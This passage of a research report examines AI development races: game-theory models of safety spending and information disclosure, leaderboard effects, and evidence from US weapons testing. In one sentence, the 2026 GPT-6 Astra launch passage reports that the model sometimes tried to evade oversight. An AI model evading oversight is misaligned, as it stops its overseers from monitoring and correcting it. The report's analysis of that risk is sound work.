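The firms' starting point also matters. If their capability is already far above the threshold, they would lose too much by waiting, so they keep racing. With a hazard of 8%, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 12% a year, two evenly matched firms would stop for up to about three years to let safety catch up. With a hazard of 6%, they would stop for only about 15 months, so partial safety gains can shorten a pause without eliminating it.

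Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard and exactly where the threshold is. Real developers know neither, and testing is one of the main ways they could find out. In their model, the threshold also moves at the same speed whatever the firms do, so nobody can choose to invest in better tests.

### How much of the gain do racing developers give back?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models a race between three developers, who each divide their computing power between research that makes AI more capable, safety research and customers. The race runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe caused by any developer ruins all three. When they race, the developers get through this period in 18 months,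 with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set the same research share for every developer, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%.

More safety research helps, but much less than the common rule:

| Share of computing power spent on safety | Share racing developers spend on capability research | Catastrophe risk when racing | Catastrophe risk under a common rule |
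|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Multiplying every developer's safety share by five cuts the risk from racing by about 21 percentage points, even though the developers speed up. At a 25% safety share, they already put everything else into capability research, so they cannot increase it further. Without that limit, they might have offset more of the reduction in risk.

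When safety research becomes more productive instead, Gan separates the direct gain from developers' response to it. If each month of research yields 25% more knowledge, risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed. But racing developers raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tries, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. This risk compensation is substantial, but well short of the reversals in Trammell's model.

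Audits alone don't slow the race in this model, because each developer still gains as much from arriving early. Audits can reduce risk by making developers do more safety research or do it better, with the limits just described. Gan interprets the White House Accord of September 2026 this way, under which AI companies accept audits but no limit on speed. If only one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%. Risk then falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve.

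All these figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusts the strength of the contest until racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would slow developers if they race this fast, but not whether they do. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule cuts it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. The finding that a common rule lowers the risk far more than extra safety spending is less sensitive to the inputs than any single percentage, but it still depends on the assumptions that no test can stop a release, that developers can't change their research share along the way, and that they know the risk they are taking.

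Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's also differ on the effect of faster safety learning, which makes racing developers speed up in Gan's but favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster learning raises the safe speed, so firms lose less by keeping to it. In Gan's model, no speed is completely safe. Delay reduces the danger by giving knowledge time to build up, but when knowledge comes more easily, less danger is left for another month of delay to remove. The inference that learning from tests encourages restraint therefore depends on the assumption that developers can find a level of capability with almost no risk and agree that they have found it.

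## Does publishing test results calm a race or intensify it?

Publishing capability scores probably intensifies a race when developers are almost level and calms it when one is clearly ahead. Publishing safety results is more likely to calm a race, at least between rivals who don't see each other's success as a disaster. Most of the evidence comes from theory, a laboratory game and a branch of biology in which scientists race to publish.

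### What rivals know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit, and better performance improves the chance of winning. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both. A state values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − η, where η (eta) is the enmity between them.

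They compare three conditions:

- No information: neither state knows even its own capability.
- Private information: each knows only its own.
- Public information: each knows both.

In these terms, testing a model in-house moves a developer from the first condition to the second, and publication moves everyone to the third.

The effect of publishing test results depends on "decisiveness" (m), which is how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. Decisiveness is low when research depends heavily on luck, and high when everyone knows what it takes to succeed.

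When capabilities are public, the payoffs in the model imply that each state chooses

s = (1 − η)r + 1/(mq)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Here r is the rival's safety and q is the rival's chance of winning. For two equally capable states, q is one half and both choose 2/(mη). With η at 0.9, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

| Decisiveness, m | Both know they are level | Both know that one leads by 1 |
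|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 9% |

A lead of 1 is large because it equals the most a state could gain by abandoning safety. A leader that far ahead can maintain full or nearly full safety. The laggard is still careless, but it seldom wins. In a decisive race, evenly matched rivals know that slightly less safety could bring victory, so both keep cutting safety.

If capabilities are private, states don't know which of these races they are in. Strong states are fairly careful because they expect to win, and most of the danger comes from weak states that win. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, averaged over all possible capability gaps, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. This is because evenly matched rivals who can see each other's capabilities quickly become more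 careful as decisiveness falls, while states that can't see their rivals' capabilities change much less.

An earlier model had given information a worse name. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, concluded that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities, and about their own. Their set-up is nearly the same, except that the team with the highest score always wins, which makes the race as decisive as possible. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

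| Enmity | Highest possible capability | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Even here, public information is safer in the last row, where enmity is moderate and differences in capability are small compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception themselves. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions seem to, because the older one describes the extreme case of the newer one.

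Both find that learning their own capability never makes teams safer. This is a weaker argument against testing than it may seem, because in both models, as in Fudenberg and Koh's, the competitors already know how much danger they face, whereas real developers test partly to find that out.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical examples, some of which fit it better than others. Between 1939 and 1942, American and British officials became much surer that an atomic bomb was feasible, and the work became more secretive and less cautious, as their model predicts when decisiveness rises. The missile race of the 1950s fits less well. The Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without proof, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the Americans knew they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, yet most of their build-up came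 after that, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000.

The model may also overstate how much publication would calm an AI race, because it assumes that only the winner deploys the technology. Under that assumption, a careless competitor that falls behind rarely does any harm, but AI companies that come second usually release their systems anyway. In a version of the model that also counts the loser's safety, Emery-Xu and colleagues find more danger under all three conditions.

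### How people respond to a rival they can see

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to play rival companies in pairs. Their main analysis covers 172 pairs. In each round, players chose a Safe move, which took them forward one step, or an Unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps and earned more. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who got furthest won a prize, but could then lose all earnings from the game. The chance of that loss was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

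The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. A group added later, facing a maximum risk of 10%, did differ from the others, but a figure caption and the regression results are inconsistent about the direction.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and found these in their fullest analysis:

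| Situation | Coefficient | Odds of choosing Unsafe multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Rival has just played Unsafe | 0.607 | 1.8 |
| Each step further behind, after both played Safe | 0.296 | 1.3 |
| Each step further behind, after only the player chose Unsafe | −0.170 | 0.8 |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | 1.2 |

The evidence about falling behind is weak, despite the paper's title. The effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). It also changes sign after a player's own Unsafe move (third row). The evidence for a response to a rival's Unsafe move is stronger (p = 0.002), though in a separate analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient drops to 0.282 (p = 0.057).

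Players could always see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment shows how people behave when this information is public, but not whether they would have been calmer without it. The stakes were also small, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The patterns are correlations that Fernández Domingos and Han found after their predictions failed. Still, if a rival's conduct matters more than its position, publishing how carefully a company works could have more effect than publishing its rank.

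### Scientists who race in the dark

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and they usually can't see how far rival teams have got. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses this field to measure how competition affects research quality. Biologists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein predicted how often each project would be cited, using features known before it began. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

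The promising projects were about 60% more likely to end up in a race. Scientists finished them two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Promising proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job is to cover as many proteins as possible and who publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. The drop in quality for more promising proteins was much smaller in these groups. Hill and Stein use these groups to represent what would happen without competition, and estimate that racing sped up projects by more than four months and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

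A survey experiment supports this reading. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival team was almost certainly working on it and others that almost certainly no rival was. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those without one, and planned slightly fewer checks. The answers are hypothetical, but they are consistent with the database.

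Secrecy clearly doesn't stop people from rushing. It may even make them rush more, because scientists seem to imagine the race as worse than it is. iSchools, an association of information schools, reports on a survey in which 877 structural biologists greatly overestimated both the chance of being "scooped", or beaten to publication, and how much it would harm them. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that scooped teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. If AI developers exaggerate in the same way, credible information about rivals could calm them, as long as it doesn't show that the race is close.

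### Leaderboards

The best-known public ranking of AI models is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The big companies kept overtaking each other there through 2025, according to SlashGear's *Is OpenAI Falling Behind In The Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Race'?*. Companies that trade places with every release are nearly level, and theoretical models of races predict that public scores do the most harm in that situation if the race is decisive. It is less clear whether this race is decisive. A small lead wins headlines and some customers, but a company that loses the top spot can regain it with its next model.

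In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked first in most of LMArena's categories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo, and the company released GPT-5.2 in December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. The same article reports that ChatGPT was losing traffic and that Altman expressed concern about market share in the memo, so OpenAI would have felt pressure even without a leaderboard. Fortune (2025) also reported that an OpenAI executive, Fidji Simo, told reporters not to see GPT-5.2 as a direct response to Gemini 3. The episode is decent evidence that a rival's success can speed up a release, but only weak evidence that published scores were the cause.

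Scores more directly influence which version of a model a company publishes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could enter several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best performer. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 50-point lead corresponds to winning 57% of head-to-head comparisons. Part of the gain is luck, so a trailing company can appear to have caught up. If the leading company believes the score, it has a reason to cut corners that an accurate test would not have given it.

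### Publishing safety results

Capability scores show how close a race is, and safety results show how careful the competitors are. In the formula above, a state chooses more safety when its rival does, partly because losing to a careful rival is less bad. Suppose m is 5 and each side has an even chance of winning. With η at 0.5, a state chooses a safety level of 0.85 if its rival's level is 0.9, but only 0.55 if its rival's level is 0.3. With η at 0.9, it chooses 0.49 and 0.43 respectively, so bitter rivals hardly respond to each other's safety levels.

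This goes beyond the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which states choose at the same time and correctly anticipate each other's safety. Publication would help where developers overestimate how reckless their rivals are, but would do harm where a rival turns out to be more reckless than expected. The players who copied Unsafe moves suggest that carelessness spreads too. Safety results could also help firms willing to pace themselves, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, to check that the others are doing the same.

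When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model had overtaken those of its rival Anthropic but still sometimes tried to evade oversight (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*). The evasion finding doesn't seem to have put many customers off. Astra soon accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the expenses company Ramp, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable.

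That figure comes from IT之家's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对OpenAI竞争压力* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. Reuters' sources said Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra, days after its chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. It was still assessing the model's safety. The sources attributed this to competitive pressure in general, so Astra's sales may have mattered more than its scores. Safety results can still outweigh strong capability scores inside a company. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on safety.

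A testing body could publish whether a model meets a safety standard and keep its capability ranking private. Separating the two is harder in tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking. The public can learn from a high score that the model may be dangerous, but rival companies and armed forces can also learn how far they have to go to catch up.

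## Has testing slowed down weapons programmes?

Testing has delayed many American weapons programmes, mostly because it exposed faults that engineers then had to repair. Missing test equipment has caused fewer delays, though one in the F-35 fighter programme lasted for years. Many of these delays held up only a formal decision about production, and the armed forces kept buying the weapon in the meantime.

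### From prototype to full production

Contractors, universities and government laboratories run developmental tests while engineers are still designing a weapon. If the results are good enough, officials approve production in small batches. Each armed service has its own operational test agency, which has ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots attempt realistic missions with weapons from those batches. According to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), a weapon is "effective" if typical users can accomplish the mission with it, and "suitable" if it is reliable, safe and otherwise fit for use in the field. A senior official then decides whether to approve full-rate production, in which the manufacturer builds the weapon in quantity.

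Until the 1980s the military services largely judged their own weapons, and members of Congress worried that the services were buying weapons in bulk based on easy tests and flattering reports. In 1983 Congress created the post of Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, inside the Pentagon but outside the services. The director's office, known as DOT&E, approves the operational test plans of major programmes. It must also report the results to the defence secretary and Congress before the decision on full-rate production, but the law does not set a standard that the results must meet.

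A bad test result can still end a programme. In August 1985, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun mounted on a tank chassis, after realistic trials found that it added little to the air defences the Army already had. The trials came late, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion and production had begun, but they saved it from buying several hundred more guns.

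### What the testing office counted

Programme managers have long complained that testing delays weapons. In 2011 DOT&E's director, J. Michael Gilmore, reviewed 67 programmes that were behind schedule or far over budget. *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* reports that tests had exposed performance problems in 56 of them, while trouble carrying out the tests had delayed only eight. Such trouble was the sole cause of delay in one programme, an Army battlefield communications system called FBCB2, whose test started a year late because the unit due to take part had been deployed.

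The office then extended the exercise to 115 programmes in DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), and updated it in DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), which covers the position in 2017. The Army's share of the update gives much the same picture as the earlier counts:

| | 2011 review | 2014 study | 2017 update, Army only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 67 | 115 | 39 |
| Tests exposed performance problems | 56 (84%) | 87 (76%) | 31 (79%) |
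| Trouble in carrying out the test | 8 (12%) | 26 (23%) | 4 (10%) |

Most programmes had more than one problem. In the 2014 study, problems with funding, schedules or management contributed to 72 delays, and problems with manufacturing, software or integration contributed to 61. All 26 programmes that had trouble carrying out a test also had some other problem. One of them was FBCB2, which DOT&E had by then assigned a second cause of delay. The finding that tests never delay a programme by themselves therefore depends partly on how DOT&E classified that one case.

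### Does the count clear the testers?

DOT&E called it a "common misperception" that testing causes delays, and blamed the faults that tests reveal instead. The office had an interest in this conclusion. Inside Defense reported at the time that the study could help the office's supporters in Congress in an expected fight over its independence, and in 2025 the defence secretary cut the office back.

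The Pentagon's acquisition chief, who is responsible for buying weapons and had less reason to defend the testers, commissioned a separate study in 2011. Gilmore reports that it reached a similar conclusion, finding no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements, cost or time.

GAO asked the military services which programmes had had serious disputes with DOT&E, and they named 42 of the 454 that DOT&E oversaw between 2010 and 2014. GAO then examined ten of the worst disputes. It found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all ten, and that only three had considerable effects on cost or schedule. One of the three was about the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford. DOT&E wanted the Navy to set off an underwater explosion near the ship before its first deployment, to see what would break. The Navy preferred to wait, because the test could delay deployment by one to six months.

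Even among the other seven programmes, officials at one reported a 12-month delay and $2 million in extra costs after the Marine Corps had to test a new combat helmet under a stricter common standard. But during that year the manufacturer changed how it made the helmet, and the changed version failed a test with small-arms fire. DOT&E blamed most of the delay on that failure and on extra tests that the programme had chosen to run.

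GAO's figures include programmes that had no trouble. DOT&E's studies cover almost only late ones, so they can't show whether testing makes a programme more likely to be late. If testers also find performance problems in most punctual programmes, finding them in 87 out of 115 programmes would be weak evidence of what caused the delays. But GAO looked for disputes, so it could have missed long tests that nobody disputed.

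Whether the test or the fault caused a delay matters more for blame than for timing, because without the test the weapon would have reached full production sooner with the fault still in it. The 87 cases are therefore decent evidence that testing slows programmes down, largely by creating repair work, as in the testing-time model when repairs take time.

Skipping tests doesn't reliably save time either. The Army wanted to upgrade a database of fingerprints and other biometric data, which troops use to identify suspects. The system had never had an independent operational test. Between 2010 and 2014 the Army tried four times to install the upgrade and had to go back to the old version each time. Two military commands then asked DOT&E to oversee a proper test, and the Army deployed the upgrade after completing the test in 2014. Programme officials told GAO that the office had helped them meet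 their schedule.

### How much time could better test equipment have saved?

The 26 programmes that had trouble carrying out a test are the obvious place to look for delays that money could have prevented. DOT&E lists what went wrong in each. Sorted by what was missing, with each programme counted once and under test equipment if it lacked any, they break down as follows:

| Missing or faulty | Programmes |
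|---|---|
| Targets | 7 |
| Test ranges | 3 |
| Ships to test on | 3 |
| Instruments or laboratory facilities | 3 |
| Military units to carry out the test | 5 |
| The system under test | 2 |
| Users, or the security tokens they needed | 2 |
| Test procedures | 1 |

Better infrastructure might have helped the first 16. Ships are a borderline case, because the Navy has to take them away from other duties. Buying more targets or instruments doesn't help a test that is waiting for soldiers to return from a war.

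DOT&E did not divide each delay among its causes, but its figures give an upper limit on the time better infrastructure could have saved. The rounded delays in its tables add up to about 425 years across all 115 programmes, and the 16 account for about 44 of those years. If better infrastructure had eliminated every delay in those 16 programmes, including the parts unrelated to testing, the total would have fallen by only about a tenth.

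The real saving would have been smaller. THAAD, a system for shooting down ballistic missiles, accounts for ten of the 44 years. Target failures did prevent flight tests in 2008 and 2009. But the missile had earlier failed six interception tests in a row, each for a different reason, and testing stopped for five years while engineers redesigned it.

A shortage of ranges was a clearer problem for MALD, a small decoy that aircraft launch to confuse air defences. According to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays*, an earlier set of slides from 2011, only one American range could produce the electronic warfare conditions the test required, and other programmes also needed it. The range was also short of qualified staff, so results took more than two months to reach the people who needed them. The operational test eventually revealed two kinds of failure that the Air Force would otherwise have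 discovered on the first day of combat. With a second range, the decoy would probably have been ready sooner and the failures found earlier.

The estimate of a tenth leaves out what may be the largest benefit of better infrastructure, finding faults earlier, when they are easier to repair. In 17 of the 115 programmes, performance problems appeared only in operational testing, and in another 32 they appeared in both developmental and operational testing. For example, developmental testers of Spider, a networked landmine system, checked technical requirements but paid little attention to whether soldiers could operate it. In operational tests the soldiers could not, and full-rate production slipped by seven years. More realistic early tests might have saved much of that time.

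Early tests help only if managers act on the results. A Stryker armoured vehicle for detecting nuclear, biological and chemical hazards proved unreliable in developmental testing. The Army went ahead with the operational test anyway, the vehicle broke down there too, and full-rate production was more than four years late. GAO explains that managers have reason to put off difficult tests because they answer for cost and schedule, and a bad result can call the whole programme into question.

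Disagreement over infrastructure can also cause delay before any test begins. In the second of GAO's three serious disputes, DOT&E wanted the Navy to fit its new destroyer's radar and combat system to an unmanned ship, because firing missiles at a ship with a crew is too dangerous. Estimates of the extra cost ran from $320 million to $470 million, and the Navy argued for a mixture of other tests. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that these destroyers should reach initial operating capability, when the Navy can first use them as intended, by the end of fiscal 2027. That is about three years late, which GAO attributes to changes in the operational test plans. The ships themselves are late for other reasons. The first 13 after the lead ship are 55 months behind schedule because of supply problems, frequent design changes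 and low wages that make it hard to hire enough workers.

### Buying the weapon anyway

More than half of the delays in the 2014 study were to the full-rate production decision. A delay there does not necessarily keep a weapon from the troops, because the services can continue to buy it in smaller batches.

Patriot PAC-3, an Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, failed to meet all of its key performance requirements in a 2002 operational test. Officials put off the full-rate production decision, by 17 years or more according to DOT&E's 2017 update, but the Army kept buying the missiles in two-year batches. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units performed well against simple ballistic missiles, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. DOT&E doesn't say whether the faults found in 2002 contributed to these deaths, so we can't conclude that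 waiting would have prevented them. The Army later changed the software to address problems found in both the test and the war.

The full-rate production decision for the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, had been pending for more than seven years when the Air Force replaced it with a less formal review. Aircraft deliveries were "unaffected", according to DOT&E's table. In 2009, the year testers rated Spider neither effective nor suitable, the Army sent 66 Spider systems to its forces under a procedure for urgent needs. Sending so few limited the danger, and units reported using them little.

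Weapons that are fielded urgently can still be tested. When the defence secretary ordered the Army to get its Gray Eagle drones into combat quickly, testers worked alongside the first units during their required pre-deployment training. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, this added no time to the schedule. The tests gave the programme early information about the drone's reliability, and the drone's later performance in the field matched the results.

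These cases show that the delay figures are a poor measure of how long weapons took to reach troops. A weapon that is seven years late for full-rate production may have been used in combat for most of those years. The figures also make testing look more protective than it was, since troops were using weapons whose faults testers had already reported.

### The F-35 and its simulator

Test infrastructure that did not work held up the F-35 programme. American pilots needed to know whether the fighter could survive the most advanced Russian and Chinese air defences. Smith (2018) explains in *Joint Simulation Environment* that a significant share of the operational tests could not take place on open-air ranges. The Pentagon therefore planned to run 64 of them in a simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, where pilots would fly against software models of enemy weapons. Officials could not decide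 on full-rate production until those trials were complete.

The simulator was originally due to be ready for the trials in 2017, according to The Japan Times (2021). Lockheed Martin, the F-35's manufacturer, had started the work, but the programme office found its proposal too expensive and gave the job to the Navy. Ludwigson (2022), in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, dates that decision to August 2017, while DOT&E dates the transfer to 2015. The Navy then struggled with the software. GAO reported that in August 2020 the programme office found that the simulator did not fully represent the aircraft and could not be used until engineers had fixed it.

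The F-35 had finished its open-air weapons tests by June 2021, and only the simulated trials remained. At the end of that year the simulator had 54 known technical problems, 32 of which the programme had to fix before the trials could start. Six of those 32 were still unfixed in February 2023, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. Pilots flew the 64 trials in September 2023, about six years later than originally planned. The programme office had certified the simulator as ready even though it still fell short of its requirements in 65 areas, according to Daily Excelsior's *F-35 jet fails to meet basic operating standards in 65 areas*.

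The decision on full-rate production of the F-35 came in March 2024, 12 years after the date first planned. The simulator can't explain the whole delay. In 2011 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was already blaming late test aircraft, slow software development and unrealistic plans, and the Pentagon later aimed for a decision in 2019, according to Defense One (2024). The part of the delay most clearly due to the simulator is the 27 months from June 2021 to September 2023, when the simulator trials were the only part of the initial operational test left to do.

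The wait for full-rate approval barely slowed F-35 production. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 700 aircraft by November 2021, and more than 990 by the time GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) appeared two months after the approval. The factory had already been working at or near its full rate for several years. Air & Space Forces Magazine called the approval "something of a formality", though it allowed cheaper multi-year orders. A working simulator in 2017 would probably have brought these savings sooner and revealed faults when fewer aircraft needed repairs, but it would not have put many more F-35s into service.

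The trial results don't seem to have influenced the decision much either. POGO, a group that investigates government waste, reports in *F-35 testing report reveals problems with production decisions* that DOT&E delivered its classified report in February 2024 and that approval followed about a month later, despite the many deficiencies the report listed. Officials had already bought nearly a thousand aircraft by then, so they had little left to decide. Fixing a design fault would have meant refitting the existing fleet as well as changing the production line.

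DOT&E had also warned in 2012 that the Pentagon's ranges could not reproduce current electronic threats. After a study confirmed this, the defence secretary provided about $491 million from outside the F-35's budget to improve the ranges. F-35 officials told GAO that, to stay on schedule, they would start testing with whatever equipment was available.

In 2023 Lockheed Martin began building F-35s with new computers, and developmental tests showed that their software was unstable. Some test pilots had to restart the radar in flight. The services refused to accept the aircraft, so the company parked them at its factories. An unfinished simulator had never stopped deliveries, presumably because customers would accept a jet that lacked a final test report but not one whose main systems kept crashing.

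The refusal lasted until the services agreed to take aircraft with software that lacked some combat functions older F-35s already had. By the end of September 2025, Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 of the upgraded jets. None of those delivered to the American services was ready for combat, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, and the upgraded version had not yet completed any dedicated operational testing.

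## What happens to testing when armed forces are in a hurry?

Armed forces in a hurry tend to pay for tests that help engineers finish a weapon and cut back tests that could delay a decision to use it. In January 2025 the Pentagon awarded a contract worth up to $1.45 billion for hypersonic test flights. Less than five months later, under a new administration, it halved the staff of its operational testing office. Rival states have occasionally agreed to limit testing. The nuclear test bans made advanced new warheads harder to develop, which is some of the best evidence that testing can speed up deployment.

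### Test flights and drone trials

Hypersonic weapons manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. American engineers could rarely test a single component, such as a new material, at those speeds before flying the complete weapon. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon picks Kratos for hypersonic testbed program*, reports that poor test infrastructure had slowed the development of American hypersonic weapons while China and Russia made progress. In 2022 the Pentagon responded with MACH-TB, a programme that flies components on test vehicles at hypersonic speed.

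The programme made its first suborbital flight in June 2023, according to Albon's *Rocket Lab launch supports Pentagon’s hypersonic testing push* (2023). By January 2025 its first phase had supported more than 25 flights, or roughly ten a year since the programme began. The company Kratos won the $1.45 billion contract for the next five years. According to its partner Firefly Aerospace, Kratos aims to launch once a week, about five times the earlier rate. If Kratos launched weekly for all five years and the Pentagon spent the full sum, each flight would cost about $5.6 million.

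Reusable vehicles may help. Stratolaunch drops its uncrewed Talon-A from a carrier aircraft and can fly it again. Its chief executive said two flights had met all the Pentagon's performance benchmarks to within 1% (Albon, 2025, *Stratolaunch hits milestone with fully reusable hypersonic testbed*). By August 2026 the company had made more than ten Talon-A flights (Wall, 2026, *Double digits! Air-launched 'Talon A' hypersonic vehicle notches big flight milestone*). That is far fewer than one a week, though other vehicles also fly for the programme.

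The Army is fielding its hypersonic missile, Dark Eagle, before anyone knows how well it would work in combat. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the missile first flew successfully with its real launcher and control centre in December 2024. The Army plans to field two more batteries by the end of fiscal 2028, and DOT&E doesn't expect enough data for a full evaluation until early 2027. The Navy, which designs the missile, ran its 2024 tests without realistic targets. Planners therefore don't know how much damage the missile does, and may have to fire more of them than they would like.

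The test bed contributed little to Dark Eagle, which was in development before 2022. It could well shorten the development of later weapons, because engineers can discover that a part fails on a cheap flight instead of losing a whole missile. But flying components doesn't show whether soldiers can hit a defended target. To test complete weapons, DOT&E wants long flight corridors over land, with areas where missiles can come down and mobile instruments to record the flights.

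In drone competitions, test results decide which companies get orders. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion programme in which military operators fly companies' small attack drones and the best performers win contracts. In the first of four planned rounds, 12 companies would supply 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each. In the last, five companies would supply 150,000 at about $2,300 each. Deliveries depend on whether small companies can build that many drones.

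A trial like this replaces a long contest between written proposals, so it can speed up fielding even if the test itself is no quicker than before. It also rewards only what the judges score. A drone that hits its targets on a range without jamming may be useless when its signals are jammed, and a company that wants the order has little reason to disclose this.

### Missile defence, 2002–2004

The United States took a bigger shortcut with its defence against long-range missiles. In this system, a rocket launched from Alaska or California releases a "kill vehicle", which must collide with an incoming warhead in space. In January 2002 Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld freed the programme from many of the usual rules for buying weapons. That December, six days after an interceptor missed its target in a test, President George W. Bush ordered the first interceptors into service by 2004. The administration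 argued that North Korea might soon be able to reach America with a missile, and that a limited defence was better than none.

Officials had planned the Alaskan site as a test bed, with a few silos they could also use in an emergency. Bush's order turned the test bed into the deployment. Crews lowered the first interceptor into its silo in July 2004. The agency in charge did not try to intercept a target between the order and December 2004.

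| Period | Attempts to hit a target | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2002, before the order | 8 | 5 |
| December 2004 to December 2008 | 5 | 3 |
| January 2010 to July 2013 | 3 | 0 |
| June 2014 to December 2023 | 4 | 4 |

In the first two intercept attempts after deployment, the interceptor never left its silo. Both failures in 2010 involved a new kill vehicle that the agency had already begun installing in operational interceptors. That vehicle didn't hit a target until June 2014. The overall hit rate fell from 63% before the order to 58% after it, but the later targets were harder, so the drop doesn't show that the system got worse.

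More than 20 years after the order, DOT&E says the system can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. It complains that the missile defence agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new feature rather than to reproduce combat. In fiscal 2024 the agency also stopped funding a digital simulation of the whole defence network. DOT&E believes nobody can fully assess how well the network works without that simulation.

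Nobody has fired a long-range missile at the United States, so the early deployment has led to repair bills but no deaths. It gave the country a weak defence years before a strict testing requirement would have allowed one. But once the interceptors were in their silos, a failed test could lead only to repairs, because the president had already decided to deploy them.

### Halving the testing office

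In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and to end contractor support within seven days. In the order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he described some of the office's functions as redundant and not required by law, and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. In a video the same day he promised that troops would get what they needed faster, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*.

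Anonymous sources gave another motive in Albon's *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025). They said senior leaders were frustrated that DOT&E had decided to oversee Golden Dome, the administration's $175 billion missile defence project. Both explanations could be true, because an official who wants a project to move quickly may see its overseers as redundant.

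Estimates of the cut range from about half to about three-quarters, mainly because they count different people:

| Who or what is counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Filled civilian posts | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian posts in GAO's breakdown by area | 89 | 30 | 66% |
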